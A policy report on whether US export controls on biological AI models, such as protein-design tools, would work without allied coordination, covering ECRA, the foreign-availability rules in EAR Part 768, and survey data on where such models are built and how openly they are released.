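# Foreign availability and allied coordination in export controls on biological AI models

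## Biological AI models and the ways a state can control their export

Export controls are laws that require government permission to send certain goods, software or know-how out of a country. They have long covered pathogens, toxins and laboratory equipment that could help someone make a biological weapon. Since about 2023, researchers and officials in the United States have been discussing whether the controls should also cover AI models that predict or design biological molecules. Groups in China, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Switzerland and Canada also build such models, and an American licence requirement does not ordinarily bind them. It is therefore unclear whether the United States, acting alone, could keep these models from the people it worries about.

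### What the models do

In this report, a biological AI model is one trained mainly on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, that predicts or designs biological molecules or genomes. The best known is probably Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of small units called amino acids, and the chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do. For myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle, the input is a string of about 150 letters, one for each amino acid, and the output is a predicted position in space for each atom. Finding a shape by experiment is much slower. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, counts about a million computed structures now available, alongside some 230,000 that experimenters deposited over forty years.

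Other models work in reverse, generating a sequence that might have the shape or function the user describes. Researchers have used them to speed up the design of antibodies and antivenoms.

Definitions of biological AI models vary. Many papers use the narrower term "biological design tools", while Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, include any model "trained on or capable of meaningfully manipulating substantial quantities of biological data", which could cover some general chatbots. The narrower definition suits export control better because a control list has to describe an item precisely enough for an exporter to recognise it.

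A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and adapt the model. Biological models often have small weight files and are inexpensive to train. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) estimated that training RoseTTAFold, a popular protein-folding model with 130 million weights, would cost about $10,000 at the cloud prices of the time. GPT-4, then the leading chatbot, reportedly cost $63 million to train. University departments can afford $10,000, including a great many outside the United States.

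Governments take an interest in biological AI models because a few of the abilities that help with vaccines could also help someone who wants to cause an outbreak. Pannu and colleagues observe that scientists can do almost all biological research at minimal risk to society, and they want evaluators to look first for capabilities that could make it easier to create something transmissible enough to start a pandemic. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, judges that most of these tools present limited risks but concedes that nobody knows how much risk some of them might add. There is little evidence either way. Moulange and colleagues knew of no publicly recorded attempt to cause harm with such a tool, and Pannu and colleagues knew of no published third-party biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. A control would therefore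 be a precaution, and a sensible one would cover a small part of the field.

### Exporting a file

Unlike a machine tool, which has to be shipped, a model's weights can be exported, in the ordinary sense of the word, by emailing them to a colleague in Geneva, carrying them abroad on a laptop, or letting an overseas customer download them from a server in Virginia.

American law also controls "deemed exports". If a person in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign national who is also in the country and is not a permanent resident, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives the example of an American who shares controlled biological information with a Canadian in a Manhattan office, which is legally an export to Canada. The rule covers technology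 and source code but not ready-to-run software, so whether it applies to model weights depends on how the government classifies them. The government has written a list entry for AI weights only once, in January 2025, and it classified them as technology. Under that classification, a visiting researcher from India who opened a controlled weights file in a Boston laboratory would trigger a licence requirement.

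In June 2026 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere, access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter, quoted in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, explicitly covers deemed exports. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than try to sort its users by nationality. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the letter was the first known use of US export-control powers against a particular frontier model. Anthropic said the government was worried about cybersecurity, not biology.

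### Licences, lists and the "published" exclusion

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. It does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The EAR contain the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of items that may need a licence. Each entry has an export control classification number (ECCN). In ECCN 2D352, for example, the 2 stands for the category of materials processing, the D stands for software, and the remaining digits identify the entry. BIS created this entry by a rule in October 2021 to cover software that runs certain machines for assembling and synthesising DNA (Federal Register, *Commerce Control List*, 2021).

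Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on its destination. Each entry gives one or more reasons for control, and the exporter checks each reason against the destination in a table of countries. Software under 2D352, for example, needs a licence for some destinations but not others. If a licence is required, the exporter applies to BIS, which can approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions. A licence requirement is therefore not a ban, but the delay alone can matter. Bloomfield and colleagues estimate that a first licence takes a month or more, though BIS can grant authorisations that last several years. They also note that certain biological technologies need no licence when they go to members of the Australia Group, the informal regime of 42 countries and the European Union that harmonises controls on items usable for chemical or biological weapons. Items that no entry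 describes still fall under the EAR, in a residual class, and can mostly be exported without a licence unless they are going to embargoed countries or barred recipients, or are intended for forbidden uses such as weapons work.

Much of biological AI falls outside these controls. The EAR exclude the results of fundamental research, as well as information and software that are already "published", which roughly means that the public can get them without restrictions on passing them on. Moulange and colleagues note that this second exclusion covers software on the open internet, apart from some encryption and firearm-production software. An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, is therefore outside the regulations. Controlling such a model would also be impractical because, as Rivera observes, anyone can make a local copy, modify it and run it privately. A new control would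 mainly affect weights that no one has released yet.

It is less settled whether BIS could stop a developer from releasing model weights. On the ordinary reading, putting the weights online makes them "published", so a developer could escape the control by uploading them. To prevent this, BIS would probably have to write another exception to the exclusion for published material, as it did for encryption. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in its *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), thinks the Commerce Department "conceivably" has the power to keep dangerous weights off the internet, but describes past attempts to block the publication of software as rare and controversial. Moulange and colleagues found it unclear, without guidance from the agencies, how the rules apply to biological models at all.

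### Alone, in parallel or together

A control is unilateral when one country applies it alone. The Commerce Department unilaterally imposed the licence requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by letter, without needing any other government to agree.

An export control is multilateral when the members of an export-control regime agree on it and each applies it under its own law. For example, the Australia Group recently agreed to add neosaxitoxin, a nerve toxin, to its common control list for pathogens and toxins, and BIS then added the toxin to ECCN 1C351 (Federal Register, 2024). The Group issues no licences. Most American controls on pathogens originate this way. BIS stated that the Group controls everything in BIS's main pathogen and toxin entries except one paragraph of ECCN 1C351 (Federal Register, 2023), so a single entry can contain both multilateral and purely American controls.

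Plurilateral controls fall between the two. Several like-minded countries adopt matching rules in parallel, without a decision by any formal regime. Quantum computers are the standard example. During 2024 the United Kingdom, Canada, the United States and several other countries each added quantum computers above closely similar performance thresholds to their national control lists, although the Wassenaar Arrangement, the regime that covers such technology, had not agreed to do so. This route is faster because regime members outside the group cannot block it, but those members remain free to sell the technology.

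### What the list covers now, and who wants more

As of December 2026, the Commerce Control List appears to have no entry that names biological AI models; a search of BIS's announcements and the Federal Register found none. The closest entry was ECCN 4E091, which BIS created in January 2025 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule to cover AI model weights. It identified models by the computation used to train them, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Moulange and colleagues put RoseTTAFold's training at no more than 3.7 × 10^20 operations, about 270,000 times less, so the entry would not have covered models of that kind. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a BIS rule effective on 19 November 2026 formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and removed 4E091. The new rule covers chips and remote access to them.

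In January 2025 BIS placed export controls on two kinds of laboratory instrument, including certain mass spectrometers for analysing proteins. *BIS Increases Export Controls on Key Biotech Equipment* (Shenai, Hurewitz and colleagues, 2025) explains that BIS was concerned about what the instruments could do in combination with AI and biological design tools. BIS did not add the tools themselves to the control list. Existing entries may still cover some model outputs, because the EAR control non-public information on how to produce listed pathogens and toxins, and Bloomfield and colleagues argue that a model's output can count as such information. The government can also impose a licence requirement on a named model without a list entry, as the Anthropic letter shows.

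So far, the case for controlling the models has come from researchers, who have made it conditionally. Moulange and colleagues included export controls among 25 possible measures but not among the seven they thought most promising. They doubted that the controls would work as well for biological models as for large chatbots, since development is cheap and scattered. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security went further in its March 2024 response to a Commerce Department consultation. It asked the government to prepare narrow controls on the weights of open models with dangerous biological capabilities, whether chatbots or broad biological models, in case they were needed, but said it was not yet asking for the controls themselves. Other researchers made similar requests in the same consultation, while technology companies warned against overbroad rules, according to Export Compliance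 Daily's *Commerce Hears Arguments Favoring and Against Export Controls on AI Models* (2024). In July 2024, the Commerce agency that ran the consultation opposed restricting the open-weight models then available but wanted to keep the option, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. In June 2025, a researcher suggested to a Commerce advisory committee a related control on robotics and cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, according to Dress (2025), *US Commerce hears export control pitch on cloud labs amid AI-biotech fears*.

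The Johns Hopkins submission also advised the government to ask, before adopting a control, whether models with similar risks would be readily available from sources that neither the United States nor other Australia Group members can control. Export lawyers call the general problem foreign availability, meaning that a non-US source offers a comparable item in quantities that make the US control ineffective.

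### The argument against acting alone

Put in full, the case against an American control runs like this:

1. Models comparable to the American ones exist abroad.
2. The people the United States wants to stop can obtain those foreign models.
3. A licence requirement in the United States alone would therefore barely hinder them.
4. Only a control that the other producing countries share would hinder them.

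This argument is familiar in export policy. Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021), in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, a background paper for Congress, warn that controls on items with foreign sources may fail and also hurt American firms. They add that the United States and its European allies concluded that controls would not work without coordination, and in 1949 set up a joint body to coordinate their embargo lists. But some of the four steps could hold even if others fail.

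Comparable models may not exist abroad for the capability a control targets. A foreign model can match an American one at predicting protein shapes but lag well behind it at designing genomes, so the two should be compared on the targeted capability. Since a control restricts access to unreleased weights, the next American model should be compared with what foreign laboratories will offer when that model is ready. The control fails regardless of foreign availability if an American group has already published an equally capable model.

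A comparable foreign model may also be out of reach, because its developer might keep the weights private or screen users. How much foreign availability matters depends largely on who the control is meant to stop. Moulange and colleagues expected misuse to come first from well-resourced and technically competent actors, such as state weapons programmes, and Halstead thought that novices were unlikely to use these tools successfully. A state programme may be able to train its own model and would then have little need for a foreign supplier. A small group with little expertise may depend on models that are free and easy to run.

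Even if both of those facts hold, it may not follow that a control would "barely hinder" its targets. A substitute that is somewhat worse, or takes longer to set up, still hinders its user somewhat. A control might also benefit the country that imposes it. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that developers who could be liable for deemed exports have a reason to test their models more carefully before release. That benefit does not depend on what laboratories elsewhere are doing.

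A shared control might not be enough, because one capable producer outside the arrangement could undo it, and China is not a member of the Australia Group. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) treats the Group's harmonised controls as a partial model for governing AI in biology, but adds that digital and biological artefacts are far harder to account for than fissile material. A shared control also may not be the only measure that would help. Halstead prefers mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which applies when a design is turned into something physical, whichever country's model produced it.

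## What US export law says about foreign availability

ECRA addresses foreign suppliers and allied governments in several provisions. In these, "shall" creates a legal duty for officials, "should" gives them advice, and "may" leaves them a choice. No provision forbids BIS to control an item that foreign suppliers also offer, but some require officials to consider the foreign supply or to ask other governments for matching controls. An older set of regulations lets exporters contest certain controls once they are in place.

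### The policy statement and the duty to seek partners

ECRA's export provisions begin with a statement of policy, section 4811 of title 50 of the U.S. Code. In paragraph 5, Congress declared that multilateral controls "are most effective" and that the United States should coordinate its controls with the multilateral regimes. In paragraph 6, it said that unilateral controls on items "widely available from foreign sources" are generally less effective at keeping end-users from getting them, and that the United States should use such controls only to protect specific national security and foreign policy interests. Both paragraphs still had this wording in the government's April 2026 print.

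This is a milder version of the argument against acting alone. A less effective control still has some effect, and the condition about specific interests is easy to meet. An official seeking to control a genome-design model could name preventing a pandemic as the interest, and paragraph 2 lists the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction as a reason for controls.

On their own, paragraphs 5 and 6 are only advisory. But paragraph 11 allows officials to use their authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the ten paragraphs before it. On a strict reading, a control would be unlawful if it furthered none of those objectives because anyone could download an equivalent from a foreign server. However, the objectives can conflict. They include stopping proliferation, keeping American technological leadership and working with allies, and an official can nearly always describe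 a control as serving all of them somehow. Paragraph 11 is therefore probably a formal requirement that is only advisory in practice.

Under Section 4812(b)(3), the President "shall" seek "the cooperation of other governments and multilateral organizations" in setting up controls consistent with the American ones. The President must ask but has complied even if the allies refuse, and Congress set no deadline for asking. The wording also assumes that the American controls already exist, since the foreign controls are meant to match them. The United States may therefore impose controls first and seek partners afterwards.

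### A process without a prescribed result

Section 4813(a)(6) of the U.S. Code requires the Commerce Secretary to establish a process for determining whether a foreign item is comparable in quality to a controlled American one, and whether enough of it is available to make the control, or the refusal of a licence, ineffective. The process must include "a mechanism to address that disparity".

This provision requires the Secretary to have a process for assessing foreign availability, but it sets few requirements for that process. It applies to items that the government already controls, so BIS need not assess foreign supply before adding an entry to the list. Congress did not specify who may ask for an assessment, how long one may take, or what should follow from a positive finding. BIS could "address" the disparity by lifting the American control or by persuading the foreign supplier's government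 to adopt the same control.

Section 4824 also requires the Secretary to report to Congress by the end of each year on how the controls are working, including how consistent they are with other countries' controls. The report may embarrass a department that has acted alone for years, but it has no legal effect on the controls.

### Emerging technologies and the three-year clause

Section 4817 comes closest to requiring officials to consider foreign availability in advance. Lawyers usually call it section 1758, its number in the original act, and technologies that the government identifies under it are called Section 1758 technologies. The President must run a continuing interagency process to find "emerging and foundational" technologies that are essential to national security and are not already in certain categories the law treats as critical, such as munitions. In *The Export Control Reform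 Act and Possible New Controls*, however, the law firm Akin Gump reads the act as effectively requiring BIS to lead the process.

The full text of section 4817 in the U.S. Code obliges the participants to take three matters into account:

- how the technology is developing in foreign countries;
- how a control might affect its development in the United States;
- how effective a control would be in limiting its spread to foreign countries.

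Officials must also hold a notice and comment period so the public can respond before the government decides. The law requires officials to consider foreign availability and public comments, but it does not set a test that the control must pass. Officials could find that three European laboratories are a few months behind the American leader, record this, and still recommend a control.

Once the government has identified a technology under Section 1758, the Commerce Secretary must set "appropriate" controls on it. With some exceptions, these must at least include a licence requirement for countries under a US embargo, including China, which is under a US arms embargo. If a biological model were identified this way, BIS would ordinarily have to require a licence for China even if Chinese laboratories had models of the same quality.

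The Secretary of State must propose the technology to the relevant multilateral regime, which for a biological model would probably be the Australia Group. Section 4817 sets no deadline for the proposal.

Under the three-year clause, section 4817(c)(2), if the multilateral regime has not listed the technology within three years of the proposal, the head of the responsible agency "may determine whether national security concerns warrant the continuation" of the unilateral control. The review is optional, and the control stays in force without it. Suppose BIS lists a model in January 2027, the State Department proposes it to the Australia Group that June, and the Group has still not listed it in June 2030. The Commerce Secretary may then review the control. Because the three years run from the proposal, any delay by the State Department in making it also delays the earliest date for this review.

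An exporter could argue that Congress must have meant something by the clause, and that a unilateral control therefore needs a fresh justification after three years. That is a fair political point, but the clause says "may", so the law does not require a fresh justification.

### The 0Y521 series

In April 2012, six years before ECRA, BIS created the 0Y521 series, a group of control list entries that expire. The Y stands for the letter that shows the type of item, so software goes into 0D521 and technology into 0E521. With the agreement of the Defense and State Departments, the Commerce Department can add an item to the series if it gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or if foreign policy reasons justify a control. The item then needs a licence for every destination except Canada.

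The classification lasts one year, during which BIS can move the item to a permanent entry. BIS can also extend the temporary classification twice, by one year each time, but only if the government has submitted a proposal to the relevant regime. After three years, any further extension requires the Under Secretary who heads BIS to determine that it serves national security or foreign policy. If nobody acts, the item drops into the residual class, whose items mostly need no licence.

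Both 0Y521 and the three-year clause in section 1758 give the government about three years to persuade a multilateral regime to adopt a control. An 0Y521 control ends unless an official renews it, while a section 1758 control continues until an official ends it. In January 2020, BIS used the temporary 0Y521 series to control certain software for training neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial imagery, classifying it under 0D521. It extended the classification in 2021 and again in 2022.

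Neither arrangement contains a test of foreign availability as such. A regime may decline to list an item for reasons unrelated to who can make it.

### Where the formal test comes from

The formal test goes back to the Export Administration Act of 1979, ECRA's predecessor. Under that act, a finding of foreign availability required the Commerce Secretary to lift the national-security control or approve the licence at issue, unless the President decided otherwise. Congress strengthened the procedure during the 1980s, when American firms complained of losing sales to competitors whose governments had looser rules.

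The 1979 Act lapsed repeatedly, and successive presidents kept its regulations in force under emergency economic powers. ECRA repealed most of the act in 2018, but section 4826 kept existing export regulations, including the foreign availability procedure, in effect until modified or revoked. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Procedures* (2020), a request to renew the paperwork clearance for the procedure, cites ECRA as the legal authority, although the regulation still cites the 1979 Act.

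Congress kept the core of the old test, comparable quality and sufficient quantity, but left out the rule that a finding of foreign availability normally leads to decontrol. That rule now seems to rest only on the regulation, which BIS could presumably amend.

### Part 768 and its four criteria

The regulation is Part 768 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. In the version current on 26 June 2026, BIS can recommend a finding of foreign availability only if the evidence meets four criteria:

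- **Available-in-fact.** The country in question produces the item or can obtain it from a third country. An item ordinarily does not count as available to a "non-controlled" country if buyers there could get it only under a national-security licence, or something comparable, from a government that cooperates with the United States on the control.
- **Non-US source.** The supplier is a person located outside the jurisdiction of the United States.
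- **Sufficient quantity.** There is enough of the item to make the American control, or the refusal of the licence, ineffective in achieving its purpose. For a "controlled" country this means enough to meet its military needs, so that American exports would not contribute significantly to its military potential.
- **Comparable quality.** The item has the characteristics given in the Commerce Control List entry and is like the American item in key respects. These include function, technological approach, performance thresholds, maintainability and service life, along with anything else that matters to the purpose of the control.

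BIS's suggested evidence indicates that the drafters were thinking of physical goods. It includes sales receipts, shipping documents, trade-fair exhibits, photographs, maintenance manuals and estimates of monthly production. Some of the suggestions would carry over easily to software, such as a comparison by an independent laboratory or a copy of the source country's export laws showing that it does not control the item. BIS warns that one type of evidence is usually not enough for any criterion.

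### Filing a claim

A company or trade association can start a foreign availability assessment at any time by asking BIS to decontrol an item. An exporter whose licence BIS has refused on national-security grounds has 90 days to ask for an assessment of that refusal. BIS's technical advisory committees can also start the procedure by certifying that an item is available to a controlled country, and the Secretary of Commerce can open an assessment on his own initiative.

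BIS first checks whether there is enough evidence to proceed, and the deadlines start only when it decides there is. For a claim from outside the government, the Secretary must make a determination within four months, then notify the claimant and send a notice to the Federal Register within five months of the same start date. The Secretary must respond to an advisory committee's certification within 90 days. An assessment the Secretary initiates has no statutory deadline.

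When a positive finding leads to approval of a refused licence, the approval covers only the items, countries and quantities in the application. The Secretary will not grant it if that one sale would itself defeat the control. Decontrolling an item also requires the Secretary to remove national-security controls on similar, less sophisticated items. If circumstances later change, for instance because the foreign supplier stops production, BIS may reopen the matter and recommend restoring the control.

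### The National Security Override

The President can keep a control in place despite a positive finding of foreign availability if he decides that removing the control would be detrimental to national security. Part 768 calls this a National Security Override. The government must then actively negotiate with the countries where the foreign supply originates to end that supply.

An override lasts six months. The President can extend it by up to twelve more months if he certifies to Congress, before the first six end, that the negotiations are making progress and that the control is still necessary. When the negotiations end, BIS may keep the control only to the extent that the negotiations have eliminated the foreign supply. If they have failed, BIS must remove the licence requirement for the destinations that the assessment covered.

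This is the closest US export law comes to requiring that a unilateral control become a shared one or end. The government has at most eighteen months, half the time section 4817 allows, and failure has a definite consequence. When an override follows an outside claim or the Secretary's own assessment, BIS must publish the finding, the President's decision, a short statement of his reasons and an estimate of the economic impact.

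Part 768 probably would not apply to biological models. If it did, a successful claim by an American developer could force the White House either to negotiate with other governments, such as those of Britain and China, or to give up the control.

### What Part 768 leaves out

Part 768 covers items only to the extent that the government controls them for national-security reasons. BIS controls pathogens, toxins and the DNA-synthesis software in ECCN 2D352 mainly because of concerns about chemical and biological weapons. A biological model would most naturally be controlled for the same reason, in which case its developer could not file a foreign-availability claim under Part 768.

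BIS chooses the reason for control when it writes the entry, so it decides whether the foreign availability procedure will be open. It could cite both national security and chemical and biological weapons. A successful claim would then remove the national-security control but leave the other licence requirement in place.

This does not fit well with ECRA, because the duty in section 4813(a)(6) covers any item controlled under the statute, whatever the reason for the control. Unless BIS has another, unpublished process, it seems to have carried out only part of what Congress asked for. An exporter could point this out in comments on a proposed rule, but it would be hard to do much more.

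Part 768 also exempts encryption software. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption products from the munitions list to the Commerce Control List, and his order exempted them from mandatory foreign availability review. He reasoned that exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed. A president who wanted to protect a control on AI models from a foreign availability challenge could follow this precedent.

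The rest of the regulation is badly out of date. It cites sections of the 1979 Act that no longer exist, and it sends proposals for decontrol to the "former COCOM regime", the Cold War committee of Western governments that dissolved in 1994. Its list of "controlled countries" includes China, Russia and North Korea, but also Ukraine and six current NATO members (Albania, Bulgaria, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania). Iran is not on the list, so it counts as a "non-controlled" country for these purposes. The supplement for items that qualify for faster licensing because of foreign availability is empty.

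### How often exporters use it

A 2014 case shows that the procedure can still work. On 16 July, SEMI, a trade association for chipmakers' suppliers, told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that Chinese firms were producing a type of etching machine that the United States controlled for national-security reasons. These machines use ionised gas to cut circuit patterns into silicon. BIS found enough evidence to proceed and defined the item by its performance, such as the ability to produce features of 65 nanometres or less. It opened the assessment on 8 September and invited comments.

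The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Foreign Availability Determination* (2015) in the Federal Register on 9 February, five months and a day after the assessment began. The Under Secretary found that foreign availability existed. BIS explained that the US entry implemented one on the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list, so it drafted a proposal for the State Department to submit to Wassenaar instead of simply dropping the control. The finding started a negotiation among allies, even though the supplier was in China, which was outside the regime.

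SEMI had numerical thresholds to compare, members who knew the Chinese competitors, and the resources to do the work. A university laboratory with a biological model would lack these advantages. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), a submission takes 255 hours on average, or more than six working weeks.

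The same notice estimates two respondents, a figure meant for paperwork purposes and not a count of filings. The estimate was also two in the Federal Register (2001) and in the Department of Commerce's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2016). Because it has not changed in twenty-five years, it is probably a placeholder, but it does suggest that BIS expects very few claims.

### Whether a court can step in

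The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to consult the public on most new rules and lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts BIS's export-control work from both provisions, though civil penalties still require a hearing. A developer who thought BIS had ignored an equivalent foreign model therefore could not ask a court to set the listing aside as arbitrary under that act.

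The 1979 Act already contained an exemption similar to the one Congress enacted in 2018. In Recommendation 91-2, ACUS, the federal advisory body on administrative procedure, described licensing decisions under the 1979 Act as final and the regulations as not reviewable by courts. That act also recorded Congress's wish that BIS publish new controls in proposed form where practicable. Section 4821 does not, but it requires the President to notify two congressional committees in advance of any proposed amendment to the EAR and explain the reasons for it.

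The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) often asks for comments, sometimes after it has already acted. *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions; Implementation of Controls on Advanced Technologies* (2024), which introduced the quantum-computer controls, added the new entries and requested comments in the same document. Section 4817 separately requires a comment period for Section 1758 technologies, so BIS could not lawfully skip it for them. But a developer could not use the Administrative Procedure Act to enforce that requirement.

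Two kinds of lawsuit remain possible. A developer could bring a constitutional claim, as encryption researchers did in the 1990s on free-speech grounds, or argue that BIS had exceeded the powers Congress gave it. The federal appeals court in Washington considered the second kind of claim in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), brought by a Chinese textile company that the Commerce Department had put on a trade blacklist. The court declined to suspend the listing, holding that a challenger making this claim must show that the agency plainly violated a specific prohibition that is clear and mandatory.

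ECRA's provisions on foreign availability do not seem to contain such a prohibition. The policy statement is too general, and section 4812(b)(3) requires only an effort. Failing to hold the comment period in section 4817 might come closer to violating one, because holding it is a definite step. Inside the department, a claimant can appeal a negative finding under Part 768, but nobody can appeal a presidential override.

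### What BIS would have to do before listing a model

Suppose BIS wanted to control the unreleased weights of a model that designs genomes. If the Australia Group had already agreed to list such models, BIS would be implementing a shared decision, and foreign supply would matter mainly for countries outside the Group. If BIS acted alone, the requirements would depend on which legal authority it used.

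If BIS controlled biological AI models through an ordinary list entry for chemical and biological weapons reasons, the Commerce Secretary would consult the State, Defense and Energy Departments, and the President would notify the two committees. Officials would be expected to consider the policy statement, and the President would have to seek cooperation from other countries at some point. BIS would not have to assess foreign models before publishing the entry, and developers could not demand an assessment under Part 768 afterwards.

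If BIS added an ordinary entry for national-security reasons, the preparation would be the same, but a developer could file a foreign-availability claim the day after BIS published the entry. BIS would therefore be wise to compare the American model with foreign ones before publishing, although no provision requires it to.

The Section 1758 route requires the most work before the government can impose a control. The interagency group would have to conclude that the technology is essential to national security, examine its development abroad, judge how well a control would limit its spread, and take public comment. The control list entry would then have to require a licence for China and other embargoed destinations, and the State Department would have to propose the control to the relevant multilateral regime.

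BIS could quickly control a model through a temporary 0Y521 entry if the Defense and State Departments agreed and BIS found a military or intelligence advantage, or a foreign policy reason, that justified the control. The entry would lapse after a year unless BIS had moved the model to a permanent entry or submitted a proposal to a multilateral export control regime. A control that lapses by default has some appeal because biological models become outdated quickly.

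ECRA directs the Commerce Secretary to maintain a process for telling individual persons, by specific notice, that they need a licence. The letter to Anthropic imposed a requirement of this sort. Before sending such a letter, BIS would not need to invite comments or find out whether a laboratory in another country was about to release an equivalent model. The requirement to notify Congress in advance would apparently not apply either, because a letter does not amend the regulations.

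## Where capable biological models are built and how openly they are released

The case against an American export control starts from the claim that comparable models exist abroad. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has counted recent models, and two research institutes have rated the risks of 57 selected tools. Both surveys found groups in many countries building biological AI. They provide much less evidence about how good the foreign models are, and very little about how well those models would perform the specific task a control was meant to restrict.

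### How Epoch AI counted the models

Epoch AI's April 2026 report, *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, covers 1,196 models released from about September 2024 onwards. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, commissioned the report.

The researchers searched three indexes of scientific papers and found about 34,000 candidates. A small language model, GPT-5-mini, read each title and abstract and marked the paper's relevance as yes, no or maybe. The researchers kept the maybes because missing a relevant paper was worse than reading some irrelevant ones. After a second check on the full texts, another language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, extracted details such as each model's name, size, training data and release terms. People reviewed the whole record for only the 72 models they considered notable, though they also checked every entry that reported safeguards. The other 1,124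 records had no further human review.

Suppose a group in Zurich posts a paper on a model that designs enzymes. The search should find it if the abstract contains both a phrase like "de novo design" and one like "deep learning". Gemini then marks the model as open-weight only if it can quote a passage in the paper stating that the weights are open. If the group uploads the weights a month later without updating the paper, the database will probably not show them.

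This method favours work described publicly in English. All the search terms are English, and the researchers left out about 165 papers because they would have had to buy each one separately. Models that companies use internally and never describe in public will not appear. The database therefore probably undercounts models, and work published only in Chinese is likely to be among what it misses.

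It also includes some systems that are not strictly biological AI models, such as general chatbots like GPT-5.2 and software agents that plan experiments. Models that engineer proteins and models that design small molecules, mostly for drugs, make up about half of the entries. Another 13% design or modify genetic sequences.

### The United States, China and everyone else

The United States and China together account for more than half of the models whose origin Epoch AI could establish. The United Kingdom, Canada, Germany and Switzerland come next with far fewer, and many other countries have produced a few each.

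Epoch AI had information on organisations for 865 models, or 72% of the total, and it warns readers to treat the geographic distribution as a broad pattern. The 331 models without a location could easily change the ranking of countries with fewer models, but they would have to be very unevenly distributed to displace the two leaders.

More exact numbers exist for protein engineering models. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 of 361 such models in Epoch AI's data to countries, based on the affiliation of each paper's corresponding author. They attributed 42 to the United States, 11 to the United Kingdom and the other 50, nearly half, to the rest of the world, but gave no figure for China. The paper came out of a weekend hackathon and has not been peer reviewed, and the 103 models may not be representative of the 361. Still,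 an American share of around 40% fits the wider pattern.

That count omits some important models. Manlangit and colleagues note that influential protein models such as ESM3 dropped out because Epoch AI files them under "general purpose", and that ProteinMPNN, a widely used American design tool, is also missing. ProteinMPNN dates from 2022, before the period the new database covers. People still use it and many other older models, so a count of recent releases understates what is already in circulation.

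An older dataset offers a firmer basis for calculating national shares, but it is a weak guide to who is building models now. It held 368 models in June 2025 and recorded a country for 358, according to Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation*. Its compilers chose historically important models and significant releases from 2023 and 2024.

A model's nationality is also hard to determine. Epoch AI uses the location of the organisation's headquarters, but Google DeepMind, for example, is based in London and owned by an American company. Of the 865 models with organisation data, 249 (29%) came from organisations in more than one country. The true share is probably higher, because laboratories with one headquarters often have staff in several countries.

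Classifying a model as American or foreign makes little sense when the team building it is split between Boston and Zurich. Before publication, the weights may sit on servers in both cities. An American licence requirement would cover the copy in Boston and any transfer from there, but the team members in Zurich would already know how to build the model.

### The American lead among the best-known models

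The United States and companies are both more prominent among the 72 notable models than in the full database, where universities produced the vast majority of models. This might suggest that foreign laboratories build many models but few important ones.

The way Epoch AI chose the 72 models is a reason for caution about that conclusion. A model qualified if its paper had more than 100 citations or had appeared in *Nature* or *Science*, if its code had more than 1,000 stars on the software site GitHub, or if it came from a noteworthy group. To help identify such groups, the researchers gave the software a list of mostly American names, including OpenAI, Stanford and the Arc Institute, plus a few British ones such as Oxford and Cambridge. A model from Stanford therefore qualified automatically, though a good model from Shanghai could still qualify through its citations or stars.

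Chatbots also raise the American total. Epoch AI's safeguard percentages imply that about 22 of the 1,196 entries are frontier chatbots. If all of them are in the notable group, which seems likely, they make up nearly a third of it. The report's examples, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, all come from American companies. Their inclusion is not evidence of whether Chinese or European groups can match American ones at designing proteins.

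An American lead at the top of the field is probably real, but the notable list exaggerates it.

### How much is open

About 58% of the models in the database come with public code for running them, 46% with public training data, 28% with training code and 23% with weights. Only 3.8% are available solely through an API, which lets users send queries to a model on the developer's own servers. Epoch AI concludes that most models do not restrict access.

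The 23% figure is better read as a minimum, because the software marked weights as open only if the paper included an explicit statement that they were. Many academics write only that their code is on GitHub and put the weights in the same folder, which may be why the figure looks low for a field with a reputation for openness.

Withholding the weights protects a small model less than it protects a large chatbot. Another group that has the training code and data can train its own copy, and for much of this field that takes modest equipment.

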